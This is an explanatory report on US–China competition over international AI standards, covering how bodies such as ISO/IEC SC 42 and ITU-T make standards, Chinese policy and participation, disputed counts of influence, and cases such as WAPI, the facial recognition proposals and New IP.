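# US–China competition over international AI standards

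## How are international AI standards made, and why do governments compete over them?

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, describe, test or manage a product, process or system. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract requires it. Standards fix, for example, the dimensions of shipping containers and the way computers exchange data over the internet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also requires that a standard rest on consensus and that a recognised body approve it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats both conditions in *The International AI Standards Landscape*. A document that meets them is a formal standard. A de facto standard is a specification that prevails simply because the market uses it, and it may matter more than a formal one.

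Few AI standards ensure that different companies' products work together, as shipping container standards do. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terminology, the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the measurement and governance of data quality, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard, which ISO (2023) describes as a way for an organisation to govern its AI work through policies and procedures, in a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, without going into the details of particular applications. A company can meet all its requirements and still make software that doesn't work with anyone else's. Much of the discussion of standards as instruments of power comes from telecommunications, where the main purpose of standards is to let equipment connect.

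### Three bodies

The main formal venues for AI standards are SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC); ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency; and the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association. They differ most in their membership.

| | SC 42 | ITU-T | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | National bodies, one per country | States; companies can join without a state's rights | Individuals and companies |
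| Who votes | National bodies | States have the last word on texts with regulatory or policy implications | Those who join the ballot on a given draft |
| Test of agreement | Consensus in committee, then a ballot with a two-thirds threshold | Consensus in study groups | Consensus in a working group, then a ballot with a three-quarters threshold |
| Main users | Companies, auditors, regulators, national bodies that republish the text | Telecoms operators and governments | Makers of equipment and software |

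SC 42 dates from 2017. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 publications, 61 active projects and more than 800 experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). Its members are national bodies, some of which are government agencies and some independent (Kerry, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, 2024). The US member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation, while China's member, SAC, is a state agency. In ITU-T the governments themselves are the members, which helps explain why complaints about political voting cluster there.

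The three also overlap. ISO lists ITU and IEEE as liaison organisations of SC 42. Liaison organisations can attend meetings, send experts and propose new work, but they cannot vote.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 went through the usual stages under earlier editions of the ISO/IEC Directives, the organizations' procedural rules, but the figures below come from the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026).

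A project begins with a proposal, usually from a national body or a committee. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. Participating members then vote, normally over twelve weeks. For example, the ballot on proposed technical specification 25566 ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *New Work Item Proposal*, 2024). Approval takes two-thirds of the members voting, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of those in favour must also name experts to do the work. Abstentions and negative votes without a stated reason do not count. A country therefore cannot launch a project alone, but a handful of countries can if most others abstain.

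Drafting is perhaps a participant's best chance to shape a standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, observe that whoever produces the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final standard. ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* form lets a proposer with a finished text ask for it to enter at the committee stage or even at the national ballot, after the stage where experts would normally write it together. Similarly, in NIST's "zero drafts" project, staff collect comments on a text before submitting it to a standards body at an advanced stage.

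An accepted proposal goes to a working group. National bodies appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity. The project leader runs the discussion, and a project editor, if the committee appoints one, maintains the text. The editor must follow the group's instructions, but has influence over how its decisions are worded. The convenor leads the working group, reports to the committee and serves terms of up to three years, with no limit on renewal. The Directives require the leader, editor and convenor to set aside any national position, though this is hard to enforce.

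When the group agrees on a text, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks. National bodies comment on the draft but do not vote on it. The secretariat compiles the comments and proposes how to proceed, though any two participating members who object to moving ahead can force a meeting. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto. The committee's leaders have considerable discretion because they decide what counts as an "important part". The secretariat also sets agendas and nominates the chair, whom the parent committee must approve by a two-thirds vote. ANSI holds the secretariat of SC 42, and the chair, Wael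 William Diab, is American.

The enquiry draft comes next, and every national body may vote on it for twelve weeks, whether or not it belongs to the committee. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only SC 42's 49 participating members voted, thirteen negative votes with stated reasons would defeat it. A draft that needs technical changes after this ballot goes to a final vote with the same thresholds, and no further technical changes are allowed. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and IEC (2023) gives the publication date as 18 December.

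At the final vote, countries can only approve or reject the text, and each has one vote among dozens. A government that wants influence does better to pay engineers to arrive early with a good draft. The timetable also favors these engineers, since ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year.

### How a voluntary document acquires force

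Kerry calls adoption in the marketplace the main test of a standard's quality. Sheehan and Feldgoise go further and treat voluntary use as the most important safeguard against manipulation, because the industry will usually ignore a bad standard that a faction pushes through. This safeguard weakens when others make using the standard a requirement.

A buyer can push suppliers to follow a standard by asking for a certificate in a tender, since those that want the contract then have little choice. ISO/IEC 42001 suits this because outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. In July 2025, SC 42 published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with rules for those auditors.

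Legislators and regulators can do the same by citing a standard. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had a reminder on its cover to voters that national regulations might one day refer to the text. Adoption as a national standard brings that closer, though it binds nobody by itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and Slovenia's national body, SIST (2026), published the European edition in May 2026. The European Union has gone furthest in tying standards to law, through its harmonised standards.

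Trade law gives governments another reason to compete over standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates products should base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. This is meant to stop governments from using domestic standards to shut out foreign goods. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which standards count as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how a government can use the agreement to favour its own companies by steering its domestic standard through a weak international body, then requiring every firm in its market to follow the "international" standard that its own companies already meet.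 The agreement constrains AI rules less than rules for products such as routers, because it covers goods and much AI is provided as a service, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation runs itself.

### What there is to win

Analysts usually name four benefits of setting a standard. A company whose technology becomes the standard has products ready before its rivals. It can also collect royalties on standard-essential patents, which anyone following the standard must use. Competitors who built to another design must pay to switch. Finally, those who write a specification can build their values into it. All four benefits exist in telecommunications, but they apply unevenly to AI.

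The first-mover advantage looks modest so far. NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the ways AI standards differ from others. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American work on a standard for the distinctive risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems opened to participants only in June 2026. Companies had already been selling such systems for years. A firm that helped write ISO/IEC 42001 may reach certification sooner, but this does not enable it to sell a product that others cannot make.

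For standards of this kind, royalties are the weakest of the four motives. ISO and IEC allow patented technology into a standard, normally on condition that the owner will license it worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin note in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that such fees make up a substantial share of some telecoms firms' revenue, and they expect AI to offer similar rents. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), an early analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, also used 5G to explain the royalty motive. But when ISO/IEC 42001 went to its final vote, ISO and IEC had received no notice of any patent that a user would need, and an internal audit seems to offer little to patent. The comparison with telecoms is stronger for SC 42's working group on computational approaches,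 which has a Chinese convenor and whose projects include AI inference, lightweight models and training efficiency. A standard in those areas could conceivably favour one company's method.

Standards are harder to switch between when products have to fit together. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure with other management-system standards, such as those for quality and information security, so a company that already uses one can extend its existing system. NIST also publishes "crosswalks" that match its voluntary AI risk framework to other frameworks and standards, which makes it easier to move between them. The AI documents that could lock people in are interface specifications, such as the protocols through which AI agents work with other software. NIST notes that engineers sometimes create these outside the formal standards bodies, so a government that worries about lock-in should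 probably watch the market at least as closely as SC 42.

The argument that standards carry values is stronger for AI than for container sizes. Kerry describes AI standards as "socio-technical". Engineering alone cannot settle how a committee should define unwanted bias, or which effects on people an impact assessment should consider. DigiChina's analysts worried that Chinese influence would tilt such choices towards government-driven technical organisations and away from the independent civil society groups that take part in the debate in North America and Europe. The worry is reasonable, but ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves an organisation to set its own objectives and avoids specific guidance on management processes, so two companies with very different ideas of acceptable AI could both conform. Values probably spread more through definitions and test methods, which legislators and other committees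 can copy without debating them again.

Governments also compete for prestige. Chinese officials refer to a "right to speak" in global forums, a phrase DigiChina traces to a long-standing complaint that China was absent when others wrote the rules of the internet. A saying popular in Chinese industry ranks companies that set standards above those that develop technology, and puts those that make products last.

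### Committees, markets and a failed mandate

Zhu and colleagues distinguish three ways to set a standard. In committee-led standard-setting, participants cooperate to produce a formal, voluntary standard. In market-led standard-setting, they compete until one design becomes the de facto standard. In government-led standard-setting, a state makes a standard compulsory. Governments can do this only within their own borders, because no authority can impose a standard on all countries. To shape international standards, they have to work through committees or markets. They can still strengthen a design's position by endorsing it at home, especially if their home market is large.

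In 2003, the Chinese government planned to require WAPI, a security protocol for wireless networks, in every wireless device sold in China. A Chinese industry group had developed WAPI as an alternative to the protocol used with Wi-Fi, which is based on the IEEE's 802.11 standards. The government said Wi-Fi exposed users to foreign surveillance. The United States and others called the plan a disguised trade barrier, and the disagreement nearly became a formal WTO dispute. China backed down and Wi-Fi became the standard there, as it did elsewhere, although WAPI remains mandatory in government departments and similar institutions.

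Zhu and colleagues attribute WAPI's failure to timing. They follow a model in which a contest between standards begins with a fluid period when many designs compete, moves into a transition when one gains share, and ends with that design entrenched. In this model, a government can change the outcome only in the fluid period. By 2003 Wi-Fi was already in transition, with manufacturers building to it for customers around the world. A mandate could still have split off the Chinese market, to the detriment of Chinese users and exporters, but it could not have created demand for WAPI elsewhere. The size of the market did give Beijing bargaining power, and scholars date a more deliberate Chinese policy on technical standards from this episode.

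The same reasoning suggests that latecomers should move early in AI, and Zhu and colleagues think there is still time because global norms have not settled. That seems right for agent protocols, but time is running out to shape the vocabulary, because ISO/IEC 22989 came out in 2022 and ISO/IEC 42001 already uses its definitions.

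## How does China take part, and how large is its role?

China moved early. In January 2018 a government institute published a white paper on AI standards. The institute saw an opening because international work had hardly begun and China was starting at about the same point as other countries. Three months later Beijing hosted the first meeting of SC 42. Chinese officials now announce large totals for their international work, but these include proposals as well as finished standards. China is the most active country in international standard-setting by some counts and still well behind Germany by others.

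### A state system that relies on companies

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is the country's member of ISO and IEC and oversees national standards. It is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which reports to China's cabinet. Like ISO, SAC works through technical committees, many of which are designed to match an international counterpart. Its AI committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, mirrors the international AI committee, SC 42, and uses the same number.

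The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does most of the practical work. It led the work on the 2018 white paper and runs the AI committee's secretariat, but does little of the drafting. Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, found that the drafters of the national AI standards were all research institutes or private companies, and calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". Officials set up the committees, companies supply the text, and SAC adopts and publishes it.

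Companies write China's standards, but the state decides what some of them must contain. For example, China's cybersecurity standards committee wrote a standard for generative AI that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks, ahead of discrimination. The committee took these criteria directly from rules that seven government departments had issued.

China's domestic AI standards programme is large and growing quickly. SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission and European standards bodies, follows Chinese standardisation. According to its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the number of planned AI standards rose from 280 in July 2025 to 344 in December. Foreign companies have a small role in the programme. Siemens was the only one to help write the first two parts of a new national standard for large models.

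### Policy from 2017 to 2025

China revised its Standardisation Law in 2017 to involve companies in standards work. The new law encourages them, along with public organisations and research institutes, to take part at both the national and international levels. It also commits the state to promoting that participation and to converting standards between Chinese and foreign systems.

"China Standards 2035" began in 2018 as a research project, and the government never fully adopted its proposals. A later document, the national standardisation outline of 2021, became official policy. Commentators often misdescribe this history. Zhu and colleagues call "China Standards 2035" a strategy, while Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the name to the 2021 outline.

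In the outline, the government aimed to align 85 percent of domestic standards with international ones by 2025. It is unclear whether this meant adopting foreign standards or exporting Chinese ones, and Zhu and colleagues think the number means little because officials can stretch the definition of alignment. Kennedy reports that China wrote or revised 2,902 national standards in 2023, and that about a third of them (999) adopted an international standard. Still, a government set on building a separate system would be unlikely to choose alignment as its headline target.

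In 2024, China's industry ministry set more modest goals for AI, which were to produce at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and to take part in developing at least 20 international ones. In July 2025, the same month as the US AI Action Plan, the government published its 13-point Action Plan for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance. In it, the government promises dialogue among national standards bodies, work through existing international organisations, cross-border open-source communities, and help for developing countries.

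### What 38 policy documents show

Zhu and colleagues have made the most systematic study of these policies. They searched a Peking University legal database for "AI standardisation" and found five documents dated up to October 2024. They added every relevant Chinese policy that those documents cited, and repeated this step until they had 38 documents. They read the texts in Chinese, sorted relevant passages into the government's targets and the tools for reaching them, and counted how many documents mentioned each.

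| | Theme | Documents (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Taking Chinese standards abroad | 19 |
| | A larger role for companies and markets | 18 |
| | Stronger capacity to write standards | 6 |
| | A greener industry | 3 |
| Tools | The Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme | 11 |
| | Training standards experts | 7 |
| | Shared platforms for testing standards | 7 |
| | Patents | 6 |
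| | Links between industry and research | 5 |
| | Publicity | 4 |

They conclude that China is shifting from state-led towards firm-led and market-led standard-setting, with the state coordinating. Their main example is the search company Baidu. In 2017 the government chose Baidu to run an open platform for autonomous driving and gave it public space for testing. More than 240 universities have since used the platform's resources, and Baidu later led the drafting of China's first two standards for driverless buses.

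The example is persuasive on the role of companies, but the counts are weaker evidence of a shift. Ten of the eighteen documents that favour companies and markets date from 2015 to 2017, so this aim is about as old as the policy. The Belt and Road total is also weaker evidence than it looks, since three of the eleven documents are Belt and Road plans, which would mention the initiative anyway. Zhu and colleagues also point out that official texts show intentions and may give a biased picture, that interviews in China were too difficult on such a sensitive subject, and that reliable data on who adopts a standard are scarce.

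### How China seeks influence

China takes part most visibly by hosting meetings. At the Beijing meeting of 18–20 April 2018, delegates agreed that SC 42 would cover societal concerns and take over earlier work on big data. Chinese authorities saw such work as a route to leadership on AI safety and ethics, according to DigiChina. But China did not gain the top posts by hosting. SC 42's parent committee had already appointed Diab as chair at a meeting in Vladivostok, and the next SC 42 meetings were in Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo. When the parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, a Chinese delegation of 29 promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

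The Chinese state has also offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Payments per proposal reward quantity, and participants told Kennedy that some Chinese delegates submit proposals of little value or split one proposal into several. One participant had seen proposals that were drafted by a language model and cited publications that do not exist. When others objected, the delegates used a language model to write the reply.

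The subsidies would be expected to encourage this behaviour, though Kennedy does not trace it to them, and companies may have their own reasons to inflate their numbers. It takes up other delegates' time, and American companies complained in a US government survey that dozens of low-quality proposals had swamped ITU-T groups. The practice also makes the number of proposals a poor measure of influence. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecommunications standards at the ITU rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021. But in 3GPP, the main body for mobile network standards, Chinese proposals are much less likely than others to be accepted.

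Better experts probably help China more than extra proposals do. China used to send senior officials and engineers who could contribute little because their English was weak. It now sends younger engineers with experience abroad, and its companies recruit veterans from Western competitors. One of Kennedy's interviewees estimated that Huawei had up to 1,000 standards staff, a quarter or a third of them foreigners who had worked for Western firms.

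Companies and institutes also divide up the work. At a CESI meeting in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, Alibaba on internet standards for AI agents, and a government think tank on the ITU. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) attributes the meeting to Chinese AI companies' struggles to meet foreign rules and standards as they expanded overseas. Standards work is therefore partly a way for these companies to enter foreign markets.

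China also writes some of the early drafts. It leads the work on SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it and have also drafted a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international draft's framework for the national standard, but told colleagues in December 2025 that the technical content would need substantial changes to suit China. China therefore doesn't expect to adopt the international document as its own. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version first, to gain an early advantage at home.

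Kennedy found that Chinese organisations commonly coordinate over leadership posts but only occasionally over the substance of a standard.

China can also shape standards without going through committees. The government has chosen 23 leading companies to run open AI platforms, each for one field such as medical imaging or smart cities. Smaller companies get data, software tools and computing power from these platforms and gradually come to depend on them, which Zhu describes as de facto standard-setting. Open-source models might have a similar effect abroad. Zhu and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that developing countries and Western start-ups choose Chinese models because they are free and good enough. This spreads Chinese technology, but it is less clear that it sets a standard, because a start-up can usually replace a Chinese model with another unless the surrounding tools and formats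 make switching difficult.

China also works through regional groups. Officials told People's Daily (*中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？*, 2026) that they had formed a standards working group for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and started joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia. They also attend BRICS meetings on AI standards, and AI is now part of the 2026–2027 standards plan of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic bloc. China is also studying how to test large models with Russia as a partner.

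SAMR and the industry ministry are having 78 Chinese national standards translated into 12 languages to make them easier to use abroad. An earlier batch of 15 included versions in Khmer and Lao. China has also sometimes made Belt and Road loans conditional on the use of its technical standards. However, Zhu and colleagues report that its many bilateral standards agreements have so far had little practical effect.

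### The 78 international standards

On 24 November 2026, SAMR announced that China leads 78 international AI standards. These have nothing to do with the 78 national standards in translation. Of the international ones, 29 are general, in areas such as data governance and human–computer interaction, and 49 are for particular sectors. Sun Wei, a SAMR official, spoke of leading their "development" (研制), as reported by Wang (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, so the total is not a count of publications. The work that officials describe in People's Daily ranges from published standards to ideas that no committee has yet approved:

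| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Data framework for digital models of cities; first part of a series on predictive maintenance; guidelines for smart water management |
| Final draft | Several standards on affective computing, which deals with recognising human emotions |
| Approved project | Guidelines for smart warehouses; AI in the running of cities |
| Preliminary project | Eye-tracking interfaces; interfaces for robots |
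| Proposal | Security of services that run large language models |

SAMR is also using a broad definition of AI if it counts general guidelines for managing water systems as an AI standard. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that SAMR calls the generative AI risk guidance the world's first international standards proposal of its kind. That claim is about a proposal, not an adopted standard.

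China's record in SC 42 is clearer. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC. That was roughly 15 percent of SC 42's published documents and 8 percent of those in progress, based on its September 2025 totals. Only two of the six are full international standards, one on managing data quality (ISO/IEC 5259-4) and one on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, and two are technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements. This is a solid contribution, mostly on technical foundations, but the total of 11 documents is far below 78.

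### Experts and offices

SAMR also reported 155 Chinese registrations (人次) in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, though an expert who joins two groups may be counted twice. In December 2025, SESEC counted over 100 Chinese experts out of SC 42's 800 or more, so China's share is probably between an eighth and a fifth. SC 42 doesn't break down its experts by country, but it does list its officers.

According to SAMR, Chinese experts hold 40 percent of SC 42's convenor posts, which means two of five. In September 2025 they held only one, in the working group on computational approaches, while an American led the group on data. By December, SESEC listed a Chinese convenor for the data group too. The percentage leaves out the joint working groups that SC 42 runs with other committees. With those included, SC 42 had eleven convenors of its own in September 2025. Seven came from Europe (three of them from Ireland),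 two from Japan, and one each from the United States and China. If only the data group's convenor has changed since, China now has two of the eleven and the United States none. Americans still hold the more powerful positions of secretariat and chair, and Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027.

China's role looks different again in counts for whole organisations. The ISO and ITU figures below come from Kennedy, and the IEC figures come from the United States Studies Centre.

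| | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees joined, 2021 | 741 | 570 | 741 |
| ISO committees joined, 2025 | 780 | 566 | 725 |
| ISO secretariats, 2021 | 66 | 100 | 132 |
| ISO secretariats, 2025 | 91 | 91 | 134 |
| Secretariats in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, 2025 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 15 | 27 | 38 |
| ITU members, 2025 | 139 | 119 | 35 |

In 2021, China and Germany belonged to the same number of ISO committees, but Germany ran twice as many. By 2025, China had a clear lead in memberships and had caught up with the United States in secretariats. The United States Studies Centre, which counts convenors as well as secretariats, ranks China third, with 373 ISO leadership posts in 2023, up from 21 in 1998. These rankings differ because joining a committee takes much less than running one, and because China's position has changed noticeably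 within two years. China is strongest in the ITU, where it held about a quarter of the chairs and co-chairs of ITU-T study groups in 2024, and weakest in information technology at ISO and IEC, the field that includes SC 42.

China does not necessarily have too many posts, even after a large increase. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of ISO leadership posts in 2023. The United States Studies Centre also compared countries' posts with their output of patents and scientific papers, and found that China had fewer posts than its output would suggest while European countries had more. Chinese subsidies may have inflated the number of patents, but the comparison with papers gave a similar result.

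None of these figures measures influence directly. ISO and IEC do not publish how each country voted or whose text ended up in the final standard. Membership of a committee may mean one delegate or twenty, and a small, well-prepared team can achieve more than a large one. Nationality can also mislead, because companies pay for most of the experts and a multinational can have staff in several national delegations. For example, SC 42's chair, Diab, counts as American in every table, but Kennedy reports that he works for Futurewei, Huawei's North American arm.

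## Has China distorted international standards?

People who accuse China of distorting standards may mean that its participants break the rules, that they get bad standards adopted, or that their influence does harm even when they follow the rules. Each charge requires different evidence and a different remedy. For example, a standards body can act against participants who break its rules, but it can't do much about participants who are better prepared than their competitors.

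### Breaking the rules

The most serious accusation is bloc voting, in which Chinese delegates all vote for the outcome their government prefers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the accusation alarming in 2021. That year the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings were instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of the norms and rules of standards bodies.

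The effect of such an instruction depends on the standards body. In 3GPP, which sets mobile network standards, companies vote individually, so an instruction can make many of them vote as a bloc. In ITU-T, governments vote, and delegates are expected to follow their government's position. China has only one vote in an SC 42 ballot, but instructions could still do damage in the committee's working groups, where a convenor might mistake agreement among many participants from one country for broad agreement.

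To find out how common such behaviour is, Sheehan and Feldgoise read what 15 American private-sector organisations told NIST when it asked in 2021 about Chinese participation in standards. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed. American standards professionals also told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that manipulation was the exception.

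Companies had reasons to say less than they knew. Sheehan and Feldgoise mention fears of a backlash in China and of a response from Washington that would be worse than the original problem. Also, most of the 15 were industry associations, which may leave out a single member's bad experience. A foreign delegate who loses a vote may never learn that someone had told the winners how to vote.

Congress ordered a fuller study, which NIST commissioned from the research centre of Exovera, a subsidiary of a US defence contractor. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) reports that the vast majority of industry experts think ISO and IEC, unlike ITU-T, have rules strong enough to stop any one country from exerting outsized influence across the organisation. It also quotes earlier interviews in which participants said that "Chinese actors rarely block anything" and tend to use the rules cleverly without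 breaking them.

Exovera could not test these opinions against voting records, because neither ISO nor the ITU publishes them. The ITU also removes the names of editors and supporters from its final texts. The evidence therefore consists mostly of what participants are willing to say, and much of it dates from 2021 and 2022, before most of the current work on generative AI. Kennedy's more recent finding that Chinese organisations only occasionally coordinate over substance is consistent with this evidence. Breaches happen, but there is little sign that they are routine in the committees that write AI standards.

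### Getting bad standards adopted

According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, a participant who wants to impose a bad standard has to get other experts to agree to it and then get companies to use it.

Approval is easiest to win where few people take part, because each participant has more influence, and in ITU-T, where participants complain of weak procedures and political decisions. Exovera examined 2,766 ITU-T work items from 2017 to 2022 and found that only two had the status "not approved". This figure may overstate how easily proposals win approval, because it leaves out items that a study group discontinued before a decision.

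The second hurdle is lowest where users have little choice, such as when a government writes the standard into law or products have to connect with each other. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that it would be hard to abandon an agreed 5G standard, even though it is voluntary. Companies have largely ignored many ITU-T standards, and some have stopped attending its meetings. This limits the damage a bad standard can do, but it also leaves fewer participants to object to the next one.

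The Chinese proposals on facial recognition tested both hurdles. In December 2019, Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were seeking ITU approval for standards that would let different firms' surveillance equipment work together. Critics objected because China's surveillance industry had grown partly by supplying the repression of the Uighurs. The Financial Times had obtained leaked documents on the proposals. The South China Morning Post's summary of that report, *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, notes that developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy, so the second hurdle might not have stopped the proposals there.

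ITU dropped a proposed facial recognition standard before approving it. The project began in November 2017, according to the work programme entry for ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). In March 2020 it moved to the approval procedure in which governments make the final decision. Nineteen European states and the European Union then proposed ending it, and the United Kingdom separately proposed deleting it (ITU, 2021). The study group agreed to stop work at its April 2021 meeting. The entry gives no reason, but the European opposition was probably decisive.

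The safeguard worked, but only after a leak, press coverage and action by 20 governments. By then the draft had been in progress for more than three years. At the same meeting, a less conspicuous surveillance draft moved on to the next stage of approval. It came from a Beijing university and became ITU's *Requirements for edge computing in video surveillance* (2021). It concerns where a system processes its video, a technical subject that is less likely to alarm a foreign ministry.

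Huawei's "New IP", a plan to redesign the internet's basic protocols, also failed. An employee of Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary, chaired the ITU group in which Huawei promoted the plan. Critics, including the body that maintains the existing internet protocols, warned that it would split the internet into separate networks. In December 2020 an ITU-T study group voted to accept no New IP projects and banned discussion of the plan until March 2022. Exovera concludes that the United States and its partners can stop a Chinese proposal in the ITU when they make the effort.

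A weak standard can still be useful to China even if no other country adopts it. If China took a domestic standard through ITU-T and then made it compulsory at home, companies in the Chinese market would have to follow it. When Beijing tried to impose WAPI in 2003, the United States could attack it as a purely Chinese requirement. ITU approval would have made that complaint harder to make. Sheehan and Feldgoise present this kind of protection for the home market as a real problem but do not name a standard that China has used for it.

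### Acceptance in 3GPP

3GPP provides some of the best data on whether Chinese proposals succeed, though it covers mobile networks rather than AI. *ABI Research* (2023), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, gives a market research firm's counts of contributions to 5G standards. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Company | Home country | Contributions | Approved | Share approved |
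|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | Finland | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | United States | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |
| ZTE | China | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22% |
| Intel | United States | 10,770 | 2,151 | 20% |
| LG | South Korea | 10,139 | 1,396 | 14% |
| CATT | China | 9,792 | 1,934 | 20% |

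Together, the three Chinese organisations had 30 percent of their contributions approved, compared with 28 percent for the other six. This seems to contradict Kennedy's finding that Chinese proposals are much less likely to succeed in 3GPP. One possible explanation is that the table covers only the largest contributors, while newer or smaller Chinese ones do worse. The period may also matter, because Schott et al. found that Chinese companies collaborated more after the move from 3G to 4G, especially with partners in the Asia-Pacific region, and that this narrowed the gap between them and established companies.

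If Chinese participants could push proposals through by voting together, all three Chinese organisations would probably have high approval rates. Only Huawei does, and its rate is close to those of Ericsson and Nokia, so its success seems to reflect the company's experience more than bloc voting.

The counts are not enough to determine how much influence each company had. In *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the "approved" kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022), Qualcomm explains that 3GPP gradually refines core ideas and does not build its specifications by accepting or rejecting individual documents. A minor correction and a fundamental invention each count as one contribution. Qualcomm has an interest in this argument because it competes with Huawei and has fewer contributions, but the argument is sound.

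### Influence within the rules

Exovera found that China often gets involved in a subject early and writes the documents that later work depends on, such as vocabularies, roadmaps and general designs. In 2013, for example, China proposed that SC 42's parent committee study smart cities. China led the resulting study group, which became a permanent working group in 2015, and up to 2022 all its convenors and secretaries were Chinese. In the ITU, Chinese editors led the work on all the standards for measuring a smart city's performance. Whoever chooses the measures can influence what cities try to achieve, including how much data they share.

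Some of the organisations involved are controversial. The speech-recognition company iFlytek led a technical report on AI computing methods that ISO and IEC published in December 2021. Two years earlier, the United States had put iFlytek on a trade blacklist over its role in Xinjiang. The blacklisting did not make iFlytek's participation a breach of ISO's rules, and a technical report sets no requirements. Exovera found almost no public information about what such organisations contributed. It concludes that it remains mostly unknown whether emerging-technology standards favour Chinese interests at others' expense.

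Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Beijing's approach to AI governance would make it easier for Chinese companies to export models, and would burden American ones with costs, friction and political dilemmas. Chinese rules cover the data a developer may use, the content a model may generate, and the steps a developer must complete before launching a service. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies.

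If another country copied that category into its own approval test, a Chinese developer would already have a model that could pass. An American company would have to either build a political filter for that market and defend it at home, or stay out. The harm would come from an ordinary decision by a foreign government, even if no one had broken a standards body's rules.

Their argument is a warning about the future and mostly concerns diplomacy and domestic regulation. They accept that the outcome is still open and that China's engagement may have been more symbolic than substantive, although they think Beijing gains diplomatically either way. The same political content is harder to find in SC 42. Chinese experts think even the China-led guidance on generative AI risks would need substantial changes to suit China, which suggests that Beijing's content rules were not simply copied into the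 international draft. The argument is stronger for countries that copy Chinese regulation directly than for those that use ISO standards.

### A Chinese-led standard in Europe

Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, told People's Daily that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, the Chinese-led standard on managing data quality, and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in Europe. If he is right, a Chinese-led standard would have a role in one of the world's most demanding regulatory systems.

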